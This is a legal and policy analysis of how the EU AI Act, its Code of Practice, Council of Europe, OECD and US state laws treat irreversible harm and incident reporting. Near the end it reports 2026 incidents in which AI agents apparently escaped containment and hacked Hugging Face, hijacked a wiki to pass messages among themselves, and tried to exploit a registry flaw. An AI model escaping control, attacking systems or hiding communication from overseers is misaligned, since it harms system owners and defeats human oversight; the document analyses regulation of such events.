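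In Appendix 1.2, the drafters divide the characteristics of a risk into essential and contributing ones. The three essential characteristics repeat the Act's definition. The contributing ones are mostly the drafters' own additions:

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or may first appear at the frontier |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach |
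| High velocity | The harm may arrive faster than anyone can mitigate it |
| Compounding or cascading | The harm can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | People could undo the changes only with extraordinary effort, resources or time, or could never undo them |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm |

Speed and permanence are separate here, unlike in Meta's and OpenAI's criteria, and a harm needs neither.

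Appendix 1.3 then lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behavior, and 13 features of the model or its surroundings as sources of risk. Most don't concern permanence. The exception is a group of capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Because of the "and", a serious but short-lived violation doesn't fit that entry, although the whole list is explicitly non-exhaustive.

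### The definition of "difficult or impossible to reverse"

The fifth contributing characteristic is that the risk, if it materialises, creates "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or changes that "are permanently irreversible".

The definition refers to persistent changes and does not mention deaths, injuries or destroyed property. If a court system can no longer work without one supplier's software, or the public no longer believes any recording, that is a persistent change. The definition does not specify how long a change must last to be "persistent".

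Any one of effort, resources or time is enough. Suppose an AI-assisted attack corrupts a country's land registry and its backups without hurting anyone. Clerks can rebuild the register from paper deeds, but the work takes eight years, and until they finish, few people can sell a house. Under Meta's and OpenAI's wording, this harm is probably not irremediable, because a feasible remedy exists, so it would qualify only if it were immediate. Under the Code, the eight years of work would make the harm difficult to reverse. However, the Code does not explain what "extraordinary" is measured against, and a repair bill of 100 million euros would ruin a small town but be a minor expense for a large country.

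The heading refers to reversing harm, while the definition also refers to remediating it. Because the definition joins the two with "or", it covers a harm like the hospital data theft, which can be partly remediated but not reversed, since the copies have spread permanently.

The words "once materialised" also mean that the Code's definition applies to the situation after the harm has happened, whereas Meta and OpenAI left open when to judge the harm. The illness from the contaminated well therefore counts as difficult or impossible to reverse, even if someone could have prevented it. A harm that people can still prevent today can also count if it would be permanent later.

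On its own, the definition is far too broad. It covers even Sunstein's example of having a wisdom tooth removed. The Code excludes such cases by requiring a significant impact on the EU market.

### How much the factor can change

Under Appendix 1.2, the characteristics "inform" the identification of systemic risks. The appendix assigns no weights and sets no minimum number, so a risk can qualify with none of the six contributing characteristics.

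On a strict legal reading, the contributing characteristics matter even less, because the Act's definition is complete without them. A risk is systemic if and only if it has all three essential characteristics, whether or not the harm can be reversed. Irreversibility can then affect the result only as evidence about the essential characteristics, above all about whether the impact is significant. For example, a harm that costs the European economy a billion euros a year costs a billion in total if people repair it after one year, and 30 billion if the repair takes 30 years.

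Irreversibility is not a separate factor in the later stages. Signatories estimate the "probability and severity" of each risk, and the Code's sample formats for this are a label such as "critical", a grid of likelihood against impact, and a range of damage in euros. Signatories must take into account what they learned during identification, so a company that has noted that a harm would be permanent should reflect this in its severity estimate. But a range in euros is a poor way to record permanence when money cannot replace what is lost.

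### The four test cases

The two-day power cut and the engineered pathogen both fall under the Code's specified risks. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on critical systems, such as infrastructure, and the Code lists biological attacks by name. A signatory has to assess both risks, whether or not engineers could restore the power or quarantine would stop the outbreak. The power cut shows the clearest contrast with OpenAI's framework, which would probably exclude it. Under the Code, its modest harm would matter only later, when the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable.

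| Case | Route into the Code | Does irreversibility affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day power cut | Specified risk: cyber offence | No |
| Engineered pathogen | Specified risk: biological attack | No |
| Leaked model weights | Usually as a source of another risk | Only if the company lists the leak as a risk in its own right |
| Ruling group nobody can remove | Open list: concentration of power | Yes, as evidence that the impact is significant |

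The leak of a dangerous model's weights fits the fifth characteristic better than any other case. But Samwald and colleagues list leaks and theft among the sources of risk, along with a company's choices about release, so a leak usually counts as a way for some other risk to come about, such as a biological attack. Although the Code does not tell it to, a company could still list the spread of a dangerous capability as a risk to public security in itself, and the leak's permanence would support including it.

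The case of an irremovable ruling group depends most on the open list. It falls under risks to fundamental rights or society as a whole, and concentration of power is one of the examples a signatory has to draw upon. It also has several contributing characteristics: the change is persistent, it would take extraordinary effort to undo, and a few people can bring it about. The change may take years, but neither slowness nor the absence of deaths or financial loss disqualifies a risk under the Code.

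A company could still make a reasonable argument for leaving this case out under any of the three essential characteristics. If the group can run its surveillance on models two years behind the best ones, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If it rules a country outside the EU, the impact on the EU market may be slight. And one government's use of one system may not be an impact that spreads "at scale across the value chain".

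The first of these obstacles could grow. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Chairs and Vice-Chairs who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They urge the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". This would spare smaller companies a heavy burden, but a danger could then drop out of the definition as better models appear, even if the harm it causes is permanent.

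Harmful manipulation also covers part of the ruling-group case. Samwald and colleagues describe it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or individually tailored messages, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. They are particularly concerned with long exchanges between a person and a model, and with influence that people cannot reasonably detect. They warn that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes.

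This description does not require lasting effects. If a party wins an election by using a model to mislead voters, the voters may find out and remove it at the next one, but the risk is still on the compulsory list. Every signatory therefore has to assess the risk that a ruling group gains or keeps power by manipulating the public, but only has to consider the risk that it does so by watching people and arresting them. Yet surveillance and arrests may well be harder to reverse, because they work on people who have not been persuaded of anything.

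### Article 7 and outcomes that never count as easily reversible

The AI Act itself has a firmer rule on reversibility in its provisions on "high-risk" uses of AI, which are separate from those on general-purpose models. Most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, are listed in Annex III. *Article 7* lets the Commission add a use if it falls within an area already listed in the annex and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already there. When judging the risk, the Commission must weigh 11 criteria, including how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it (paragraph 2(i)).

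Under this criterion, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible", however easy they are to reverse in practice. Suppose an automated system refuses a woman housing benefit because of her ethnic origin, and an official notices within the hour and pays her in full. Most people would call that easy to reverse, but the Commission is not allowed to classify it that way, because the refusal affected her right not to suffer discrimination.

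The rule therefore covers much more than physical loss. Fundamental rights in EU law include privacy, data protection, free expression and a fair trial, so the damage can consist entirely of a decision, a disclosure or a missed opportunity. The rule is probably this broad because officials can correct only the errors that somebody notices, and many people whom a computer system has treated unfairly never learn why they were turned down.

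The rule also limits how much the criterion can affect a decision. The Commission can add a use to the list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and under the rule such harms never count as easily reversible. Ease of correction can therefore hardly ever be a reason to leave a use off the list. The Commission can still consider how hard an outcome is to reverse, which may range from awkward to impossible.

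Other criteria in Article 7 cover matters that the Code leaves to judgment. The Commission considers whether people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out, and whether the organization using the system has much more power than they do. It also considers what redress EU law already provides, but it must ignore claims for damages, so the possibility of suing for money does not make a use less risky in its assessment. This is close to the United Nations view that a harm can remain irremediable even after compensation. Dependence and imbalance of power are also part of entrenchment, but here they concern an individual dealing with a bank or a public authority.

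The same criteria apply when the Commission considers removing a use from the list, so it could not justify a removal by arguing that an appeals process quickly corrects any discrimination. But Article 7 binds only the Commission, not companies looking for systemic risks in their own models. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union also postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, including Article 7, until December 2, 2027.

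### HUDERIA and the position of the person harmed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, gives reversibility a larger role. Its assessment method, HUDERIA, is not legally binding, and governments and companies can use it for any kind of AI system. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility. These are the same three elements as in the UN Guiding Principles, which use the term "irremediable character" for the third. A footnote adds that others call reversibility "remediability".

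Reversibility here means how far those affected could return to their "pre-impact situation or equivalent". This can differ between people who suffer the same harm. If a faulty system stops two families' benefits for three months, the family with savings can wait for the back payment, while the other may lose its home. For this reason, the Council of Europe asks assessors to take account of age, social position and circumstances. The Code has no equivalent. Its definition concerns the effort that remediation takes, but does not specify whose effort or whose losses count.

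HUDERIA counts a harm's duration as part of its scope, along with the number of people affected, and treats reversibility separately. A harm can therefore be both long-lasting and reversible, such as a wrong entry that stays on a credit record for six years because nobody asks to have it removed.

Assessors consider reversibility for every harm they identify, but the Council of Europe prescribes no score for it and no formula for combining it with the other factors. The choice of formula can change which harm ranks first. For example, if each factor is marked from 1 to 5, the wrongful deportation of one family might get 4 for scale, 1 for scope and 5 for difficulty of reversal, while late pension payments to thousands of people might get 3, 4 and 2. The deportation ranks first if the assessor adds the marks (10 to 9), but the late pensions rank first if the assessor multiplies them (24 to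 20).

A method built around restoring individuals is less suited to damage to institutions, which the Council of Europe addresses in a separate recommendation. For democracy and the rule of law, assessors may consider widespread and "long-lasting effects on persons, institutions and society in general". The irremovable ruling group would clearly qualify, and assessors would not need to show that a frontier model was involved or that the EU market suffered.

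HUDERIA also keeps the UN idea that delay can make a harm worse. An organization choosing which problems to tackle first should consider whether waiting would make any of them less reversible. Neither the Code's fifth characteristic nor Article 7 includes that consideration.

### Arguments for and against a weighing factor

The Code's approach can catch slow harms, such as a public agency's growing dependence on an AI system, while people can still remedy them. A signatory can list such dependence as a risk to society as a whole and note that it would be hard to reverse later. In the Code's recital on the precautionary principle, signatories also accept that they should extrapolate current rates of adoption when they identify risks. This matters because dependence may look harmless when 5 percent of agencies use a system but be very hard to undo when 90 percent do.

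An open list also works better for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI tracks only capabilities it can test for. The Code normally requires companies to set measurable risk levels, but for risks outside the four specified ones, it allows other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. A company can therefore still include a harm like concentration of power, even if no benchmark exists for it.

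The objection is that a signatory can note that a harm would be permanent and then do nothing about it. Two companies might agree that a danger is slow, far-reaching and almost impossible to reverse. Both would follow Measure 2.1 even if one identified it as a systemic risk and the other decided that its impact on the EU market was not significant enough. Since each identified risk brings more work and could delay a release, companies have a reason to decide that the impact is too small.

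The Code places some checks on this. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report describing how it looked for risks of the five types, so officials can see whether it took the exercise seriously. Signatories also accept that they should interpret the appendix in good faith when in doubt. But the same recital directs them to the probability and severity of harm and to the Act's definition of systemic risk, not to the permanence of harm. And although the report must describe the process, the Code does not expressly require a reason for each risk that the company considered and dropped.

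Framework reviews can also miss slow harms. Signatories review their safety frameworks at least once a year after placing a model on the market, taking into account how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. If a dependence takes 15 years to become irreversible, signatories may truthfully conclude in each review that the next year will change very little. The fifth characteristic would apply to the end result, but signatories don't have to consider that result in any single review.

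The drafters could reduce this discretion without making irreversibility an entry condition. They could require a company to give written reasons whenever it leaves out a risk that it accepts would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Or they could borrow the technique of Article 7 and name some outcomes that a signatory may never treat as insignificant, such as the loss of any practical means of removing a government.

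## Irreversible disruption as a trigger for incident reports

In the EU AI Act, irreversibility is part of a legal trigger only in the definition of a "serious incident", which companies must report to the authorities. It applies there only to the disruption of critical infrastructure. A company has two days to report such a disruption, although finding out whether anyone can reverse it may take much longer.

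### Four kinds of serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, in either its management or its operation
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
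- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Any one of the four is enough, and only (b) requires irreversibility. A warehouse that burns down counts under (d) even if the insurer pays for a new one. A nationwide blackout counts under (b) only if it is both serious and irreversible, but it could still count under (a) if it killed someone.

Two reporting duties rely on this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, so the Code of Practice sets the deadlines.

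The Article 73 duty will have little practical effect for some time because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been delayed. Those rules are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which the amendments postpone to December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products, the delay lasts until August 2, 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Even then, (b) will not apply in sectors that already have their own incident-reporting rules. Companies in those sectors will report only fundamental-rights violations under Article 73, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

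### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets four reporting deadlines for general-purpose models. They run from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Initial report within | What the model led to | Must the harm be irreversible? | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | Not the two-day power cut, because engineers restored the supply |
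| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No | The leaked weights, and the attack behind the power cut |
| 10 days | A death | No | The engineered pathogen |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | No | The ruling group, if its surveillance breaks EU law |

These deadlines don't depend on how permanent the harm is. A death is final, yet the company has ten days to report it, and five days to report stolen weights, which nobody can recall. The two-day deadline for infrastructure disruption probably reflects how many people depend on the infrastructure. If so, it is odd to require that the disruption be irreversible, because outside help is most useful while engineers can still end it.

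The better defense of limiting reports to irreversible disruption is that outages are common and authorities cannot study them all. But irreversibility is a crude filter, since it excludes the largest temporary blackout along with the smallest. Another defense is that an early report lets officials warn others who use the same AI system. That is a good reason to report quickly, but a warning about a failure that engineers fixed in two days would help other operators just as much.

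The five-day category is an addition to Article 3(49), which doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so a company could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the four outcomes, such as serious harm to property. The more natural reading of Measure 9.3 is that a serious breach is enough on its own.

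### Judging irreversibility in two days

A company often can't know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. Engineers may need a week to test backups or inspect a damaged turbine, and the answer can depend on whether a manufacturer has a spare part.

Under the Code, a signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the disruption, so it can't wait for proof of causation. But the Code has no matching rule for a signatory that only suspects the disruption is irreversible.

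Waiting for certainty is also risky. A developer might learn on Monday that its model was involved in an outage, and engineers might discover on Tuesday of the next week that the damage is permanent. The two-day deadline ran from Monday, so it passed before anyone knew it applied. The Code allows for "exceptional circumstances", which might excuse the delay, but a cautious company would report by the first Wednesday.

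*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which the Commission published for consultation that September, says that the provider of a high-risk system should submit an initial report if it is still unclear after two days whether an incident is irreversible. Article 73 allows an initial report to be incomplete. Without the guidance's instruction, a provider could argue that it doesn't know of a "serious incident" until it knows the disruption is irreversible, and so postpone the deadline by not investigating.

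The Commission's draft guidance covers only incident reporting under Article 73, not reporting by developers of general-purpose models. But it interprets the same definition, so it is the best available guide to how the Commission understands "irreversible". The Commission does not appear to have finalized it, since Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena make a broader case for reporting under uncertainty in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They discuss US state laws, under which most reportable "critical safety incidents" must involve injury, death or large losses. They argue that a report is meant to produce information about an incident, so a law shouldn't require a company to have that information before it reports. Where reporting quickly would interfere with repairs, they suggest a simple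 notice first and a fuller report later. The Commission's instruction applies the same reasoning to irreversibility.

### How the Commission interprets "irreversible"

In the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it might create an imminent threat to life or physical safety, destroys key infrastructure, or disrupts social and economic activities. It must also be irreversible, and the Commission lists five things to consider:

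- whether people must rebuild physical infrastructure, or have lost specialized equipment that is not readily available
- contamination of water, soil or air
- damage to essential records (patient files, population registers or payment histories, for example) that nobody can reliably undo
- the permanent loss of a critical node, such as a rail junction or power substation, that would take years to repair or replace
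- the loss of a satellite whose replacement typically takes years

Most of these are irreversible only in the relative sense. A city can build a new substation in four years, and crews can clean many polluted rivers. The Commission therefore uses "irreversible" much as climate scientists do, which makes (b) considerably broader than it would be if the word were read literally.

The draft sets no minimum period for rebuilding infrastructure, although replacing a substation or satellite counts toward irreversibility only if it takes years. If a flood-control system fails and water washes away a small bridge, the army may put up a replacement within a week. On a literal reading, the disruption still points toward irreversibility because the bridge had to be rebuilt.

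The Act doesn't mention permanence in (d), but the Commission treats it as one factor in judging harm to property or the environment, whereas for infrastructure it is a condition. To decide whether harm to property is serious, a provider should consider whether the property can be restored to its former state, its cultural significance, the effect on people's livelihoods, and other factors. For environmental harm, the Commission points to an EU directive on environmental crime that includes reversibility among the elements to weigh.

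For health, the Commission counts temporary as well as permanent impairment. In a footnote on seriousness in general, it tells providers to consider the scale and scope of the harm "as well as its monetary value". The UN's criteria also include scale and scope, but their third element is irremediable character rather than monetary value.

### A hospital network that fails for three days

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, built on a general-purpose model, to maintain its computer network. On Monday the agent makes a faulty change that brings the network down and damages several databases. The hospital tells the model's developer the same day. Engineers restore the network on Thursday, but the following Tuesday staff find that a month of clinical notes for 4,000 patients is gone, with no usable backup.

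EU law defines critical infrastructure as a facility, network or system that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". A hospital network fits this definition if staff can't safely treat patients without it. An outage of that network is serious if, for example, doctors can't see which drugs a patient is allergic to.

It is harder to decide whether the disruption was irreversible. The definition refers to an irreversible disruption of the hospital's "management or operation", and operations resumed on Thursday. On a strict reading, the disruption was therefore reversible, and only the loss of the notes is permanent. Under the Commission's draft, however, the loss of patient data that nobody can reliably reconstruct counts toward an irreversible disruption. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because even if all its computers work, a hospital has not returned to normal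 when it is treating cancer patients without knowing their recent doses.

The answer still depends on what the hospital lost. Staff may be able to reconstruct the notes if laboratories and family doctors have copies of most results, and files such as old parking permits aren't essential records. The draft sets no minimum number or share of records.

If the developer follows the cautious approach and reports on Wednesday, the Code leads to this timetable:

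| Day | Event | Report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The developer learns that its model was involved | None yet |
| 2 (Wednesday) | The network is still down, and nobody has tested all the backups | Initial report due |
| 3 (Thursday) | Engineers restore the network | None |
| 8 (Tuesday) | Staff find that the notes are gone | No immediate deadline; the next report includes the loss |
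| 30 | The incident is still unresolved | Intermediate report due, four weeks after the first |
| 40 | The developer has taken corrective measures | None yet |
| 100 | Sixty days have passed since the incident was resolved | Final report due, with an analysis of the root cause |

In this example, whether the disruption counts as "irreversible" could determine whether the developer has to report it at all. The agent made a mistake and nobody attacked the network, so the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches probably doesn't apply. If no patient suffers serious harm, the 10-day and 15-day deadlines may not apply either, although losing so much personal data might infringe EU data protection law. If criminals had hijacked the agent, the developer would have had to report within five days anyway, and a finding that the disruption was irreversible would have shortened the deadline by only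 three days.

### When a permanent harm counts as resolved

The developer could treat the hospital incident as resolved on day 40 even though the notes are still missing. Samwald and colleagues define a serious incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks.

The words "if possible" are necessary because nobody can rectify a death, and without them a developer would have to send the AI Office an update every four weeks forever. But they also mean that an incident can count as "resolved" when the victims haven't recovered, so the hospital's patients could be in the same position on day 100 as on day 8.

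The signatory makes the first judgment about what is possible, and the Code gives no standard for that judgment. For example, specialists might recover half the notes from damaged disks for 2 million euros. Whether that counts as "possible" presumably depends on who would pay, and the word "feasible" in Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks has the same problem. The definition requires the signatory to adopt measures, but not to show that they worked.

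Officials can check some of this because each report must describe the harm, those affected, and what the signatory has done or intends to do. But the Code's list of required information does not include whether the harm is reversible, so even with a complete final report, an official might have to infer this from the description.

Evidence about an incident can also disappear permanently. The drafters warn in a recital that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. Signatories therefore agree to start tracking such information before an incident occurs and to keep their documentation for at least five years.

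### The OECD's serious incidents and disasters

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses almost the same wording as the EU. The Commission quotes the OECD's definitions in its draft guidance and aims to align with them where possible.

Under the OECD's definitions, any disruption of critical infrastructure can be an "AI incident", but only a "serious and irreversible" one is a "serious AI incident". For the other kinds of harm, the definition of a serious incident mostly just adds the word "serious", or replaces injury with death and serious harm to health. A two-day power cut caused by AI would therefore be an AI incident but, on the infrastructure test alone, not a serious one.

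The OECD's highest category is an "AI disaster", a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. The effects may be brief and local or widespread and long-lasting, so they don't have to be permanent.

These definitions do not fit together well. Suppose a week-long blackout overwhelms a small country until its neighbors send generators, and engineers then restore everything. The country could not cope alone, as the definition of a disaster requires. But a disaster must also be a serious incident, and the disruption does not meet that definition because it was reversible. The blackout would have to qualify through deaths or through "serious harm to property, communities or the environment". It would probably qualify as serious harm to communities, which the EU's version does not mention.

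The OECD incident monitor's entry on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the event as an AI incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. An AI system generated that label, which is not an official OECD view. A disruption does not have to be irreversible to count as an ordinary incident, but the same reasoning would not be enough under the EU's definition, which requires the disruption to be irreversible. According to the entry, no customer data was stolen.

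### The incident reports of 2026

The known disputes over incident reports in 2026 were about how serious an event must be and whether the Act covered it, not whether the harm was irreversible.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required that report but might not require one in future cases. The Code's five-day category for cyberattacks fits the breach far better than the two-day category.

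The second case is harder to classify. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Ana Maria Constantin observed in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) that the incident fits neither the Code's deadline for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. If nobody was harmed, it may have been what the Code calls a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own.

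Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but declined to say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, lists the wiki incident among those OpenAI did not report. The first account is probably right because it relies on a named official speaking about this case.

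Euractiv focused on a third incident, in which OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly, and noted that the law isn't entirely clear on how serious an incident must be to require a report.

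By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Risto Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices in response.

The scope of the Act's research exemption is also disputed. The exemption covers research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. As MLex (2026) reported, it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a closed test and attacks real systems, as happened at Hugging Face. If the exemption covers such escapes, a developer whose unreleased model permanently destroyed a hospital's records might not have to report it under the Act, however the definition is worded.

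## Deaths and dollars in US state laws

California's and New York's frontier-model laws define the risks they cover by the number of casualties and the dollar value of the damage. The words "irreversible", "irreparable" and "irremediable" do not appear in California's SB 53, the vetoed bill that preceded it, New York's RAISE Act as the governor first signed it, or the definitions and reporting rules of the amended RAISE Act. These laws can therefore cover a large harm that people can fully repair, and may leave out a smaller one that is permanent.

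### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework and explain how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk".

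Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

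- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A developer's "work" here includes storing a model. If thieves steal poorly secured weights and use them to make a weapon that kills people, the developer's storage of the model may have contributed to the deaths.

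*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill covers these acts because each took expert knowledge before frontier models. The committee was following a state working group's advice to concentrate on dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. This focus is close to the "net new" criterion in Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks.

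"Property" includes intangible property, so an erased database or a stolen trade secret can count toward the billion dollars, but a fall in the value of a company's shares cannot. If an attack destroys $300 million worth of a bank's records and reduces its market value by $5 billion, the loss under SB 53 is $300 million.

The legislature also excluded risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excluded information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Under that wording, a model's dangerous answers are not exempt just because the model has leaked and anyone can get them from it. But if someone copies the answers onto an ordinary website, another model that gives the same information may be exempt.

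### The older term "critical harm"

The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered weapons that cause mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and criminal conduct by a largely unsupervised model, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

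It also added "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". This clause gives no figure and is the only part of these definitions that could cover a harm not listed. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee quotes, he objects that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, but he does not criticize its definition of harm.

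The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) borrowed the term "critical harm" and defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Like SB 1047, this version prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

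Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise kept some of New York's provisions but not its definition of harm. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

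The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) replaces "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", using California's figures, conduct and exclusions. It also removes the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first signed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or injuries | "Mass casualties", with no figure | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
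| Money | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
| Clause for unlisted harms | Yes, if of comparable severity | No | No |

### Size without recovery

The figures measure the size of a loss, not whether anyone can recover from it. If an AI-run attack burned down $1.2 billion worth of warehouses, the loss would exceed California's threshold even if insurers paid for new ones within a year. If a similar attack destroyed a small nation's only language archive, with a market value of $3 million, the loss would fall far below the threshold even though nobody could ever replace the archive.

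SB 53's casualty threshold also doesn't distinguish reversible from irreversible harm. It counts serious injuries together with deaths, so 51 people with badly broken legs count as much as 51 dead, even if all the injured walk again within months. The threshold covers a great deal of irreversible harm, because death is irreversible, but it excludes an attack that kills 50 people.

How to count money that victims get back is less clear, because SB 53 has no rule for deducting recoveries. If a model steals $1.5 billion and banks recover $1 billion the next morning, the loss could be counted as $1.5 billion, well above the threshold, or $500 million, well below it. The more natural reading is that the property was lost when it was taken. A court that counted only the final loss would in effect make remediability part of the test.

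### Two hundred thefts and one theft

The single-incident rule can exclude a very large total loss. If AI agents acting without supervision stole $2 billion from one bank in a single theft, the loss would be twice California's $1 billion threshold. If they stole the same amount in 200 separate thefts of $10 million each, at least 101 of those thefts would have to count as one incident to exceed the threshold.

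California does not define "incident", so whether several thefts count as one incident depends on how they are connected. Prosecutors have a good argument that they do if one agent uses the same software flaw to rob 200 companies in a night, but almost none if 200 gangs use the same model over a year.

The legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors grouping the thefts together in intermediate cases. But SB 1047 had expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks", and SB 53 has no such phrase, which suggests that legislators deliberately left it out.

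Neither version of "critical harm" had this problem. As first signed, the RAISE Act covered $1 billion in damages resulting from a developer's use, storage or release of a model, so the 200 thefts could have counted together if they met its other conditions. The amendment therefore broadened New York's law for a single attack that kills 60 people but narrowed it for ten attacks that kill 40 each.

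The rule probably exists to keep ordinary crime out of a law about catastrophes. Millions of small frauds may add up to billions of dollars, but police, banks and consumer agencies already deal with them. The rule also excludes harm that builds up through many small events, even if it becomes impossible to undo. Meta and OpenAI include slow harm in their definitions if nobody can remedy it. California's law has no such provision, but it may still cover a single incident that does its damage slowly, such as a release of radioactive material that kills people over several years.

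### The four test cases

Of the four test cases, only the engineered pathogen clearly qualifies under California's definition, which New York now shares.

| Case | Catastrophic risk? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day power cut | Possibly | Whether the model acted unsupervised, and the number of casualties or the value of lost property |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes, with more than 50 casualties | Whether the model gave expert-level help |
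| Leaked model weights | Not by themselves | Whether the leak could contribute to a listed kind of attack |
| Ruling group nobody can remove | No | No part of the definition concerns political power |

The power cut could qualify even though engineers restore the supply in two days, but only if the model carried out the cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or while evading someone's control. An attack in which people direct the model at every step would probably fall outside the definition. SB 1047 had covered this case by including models that provide "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure.

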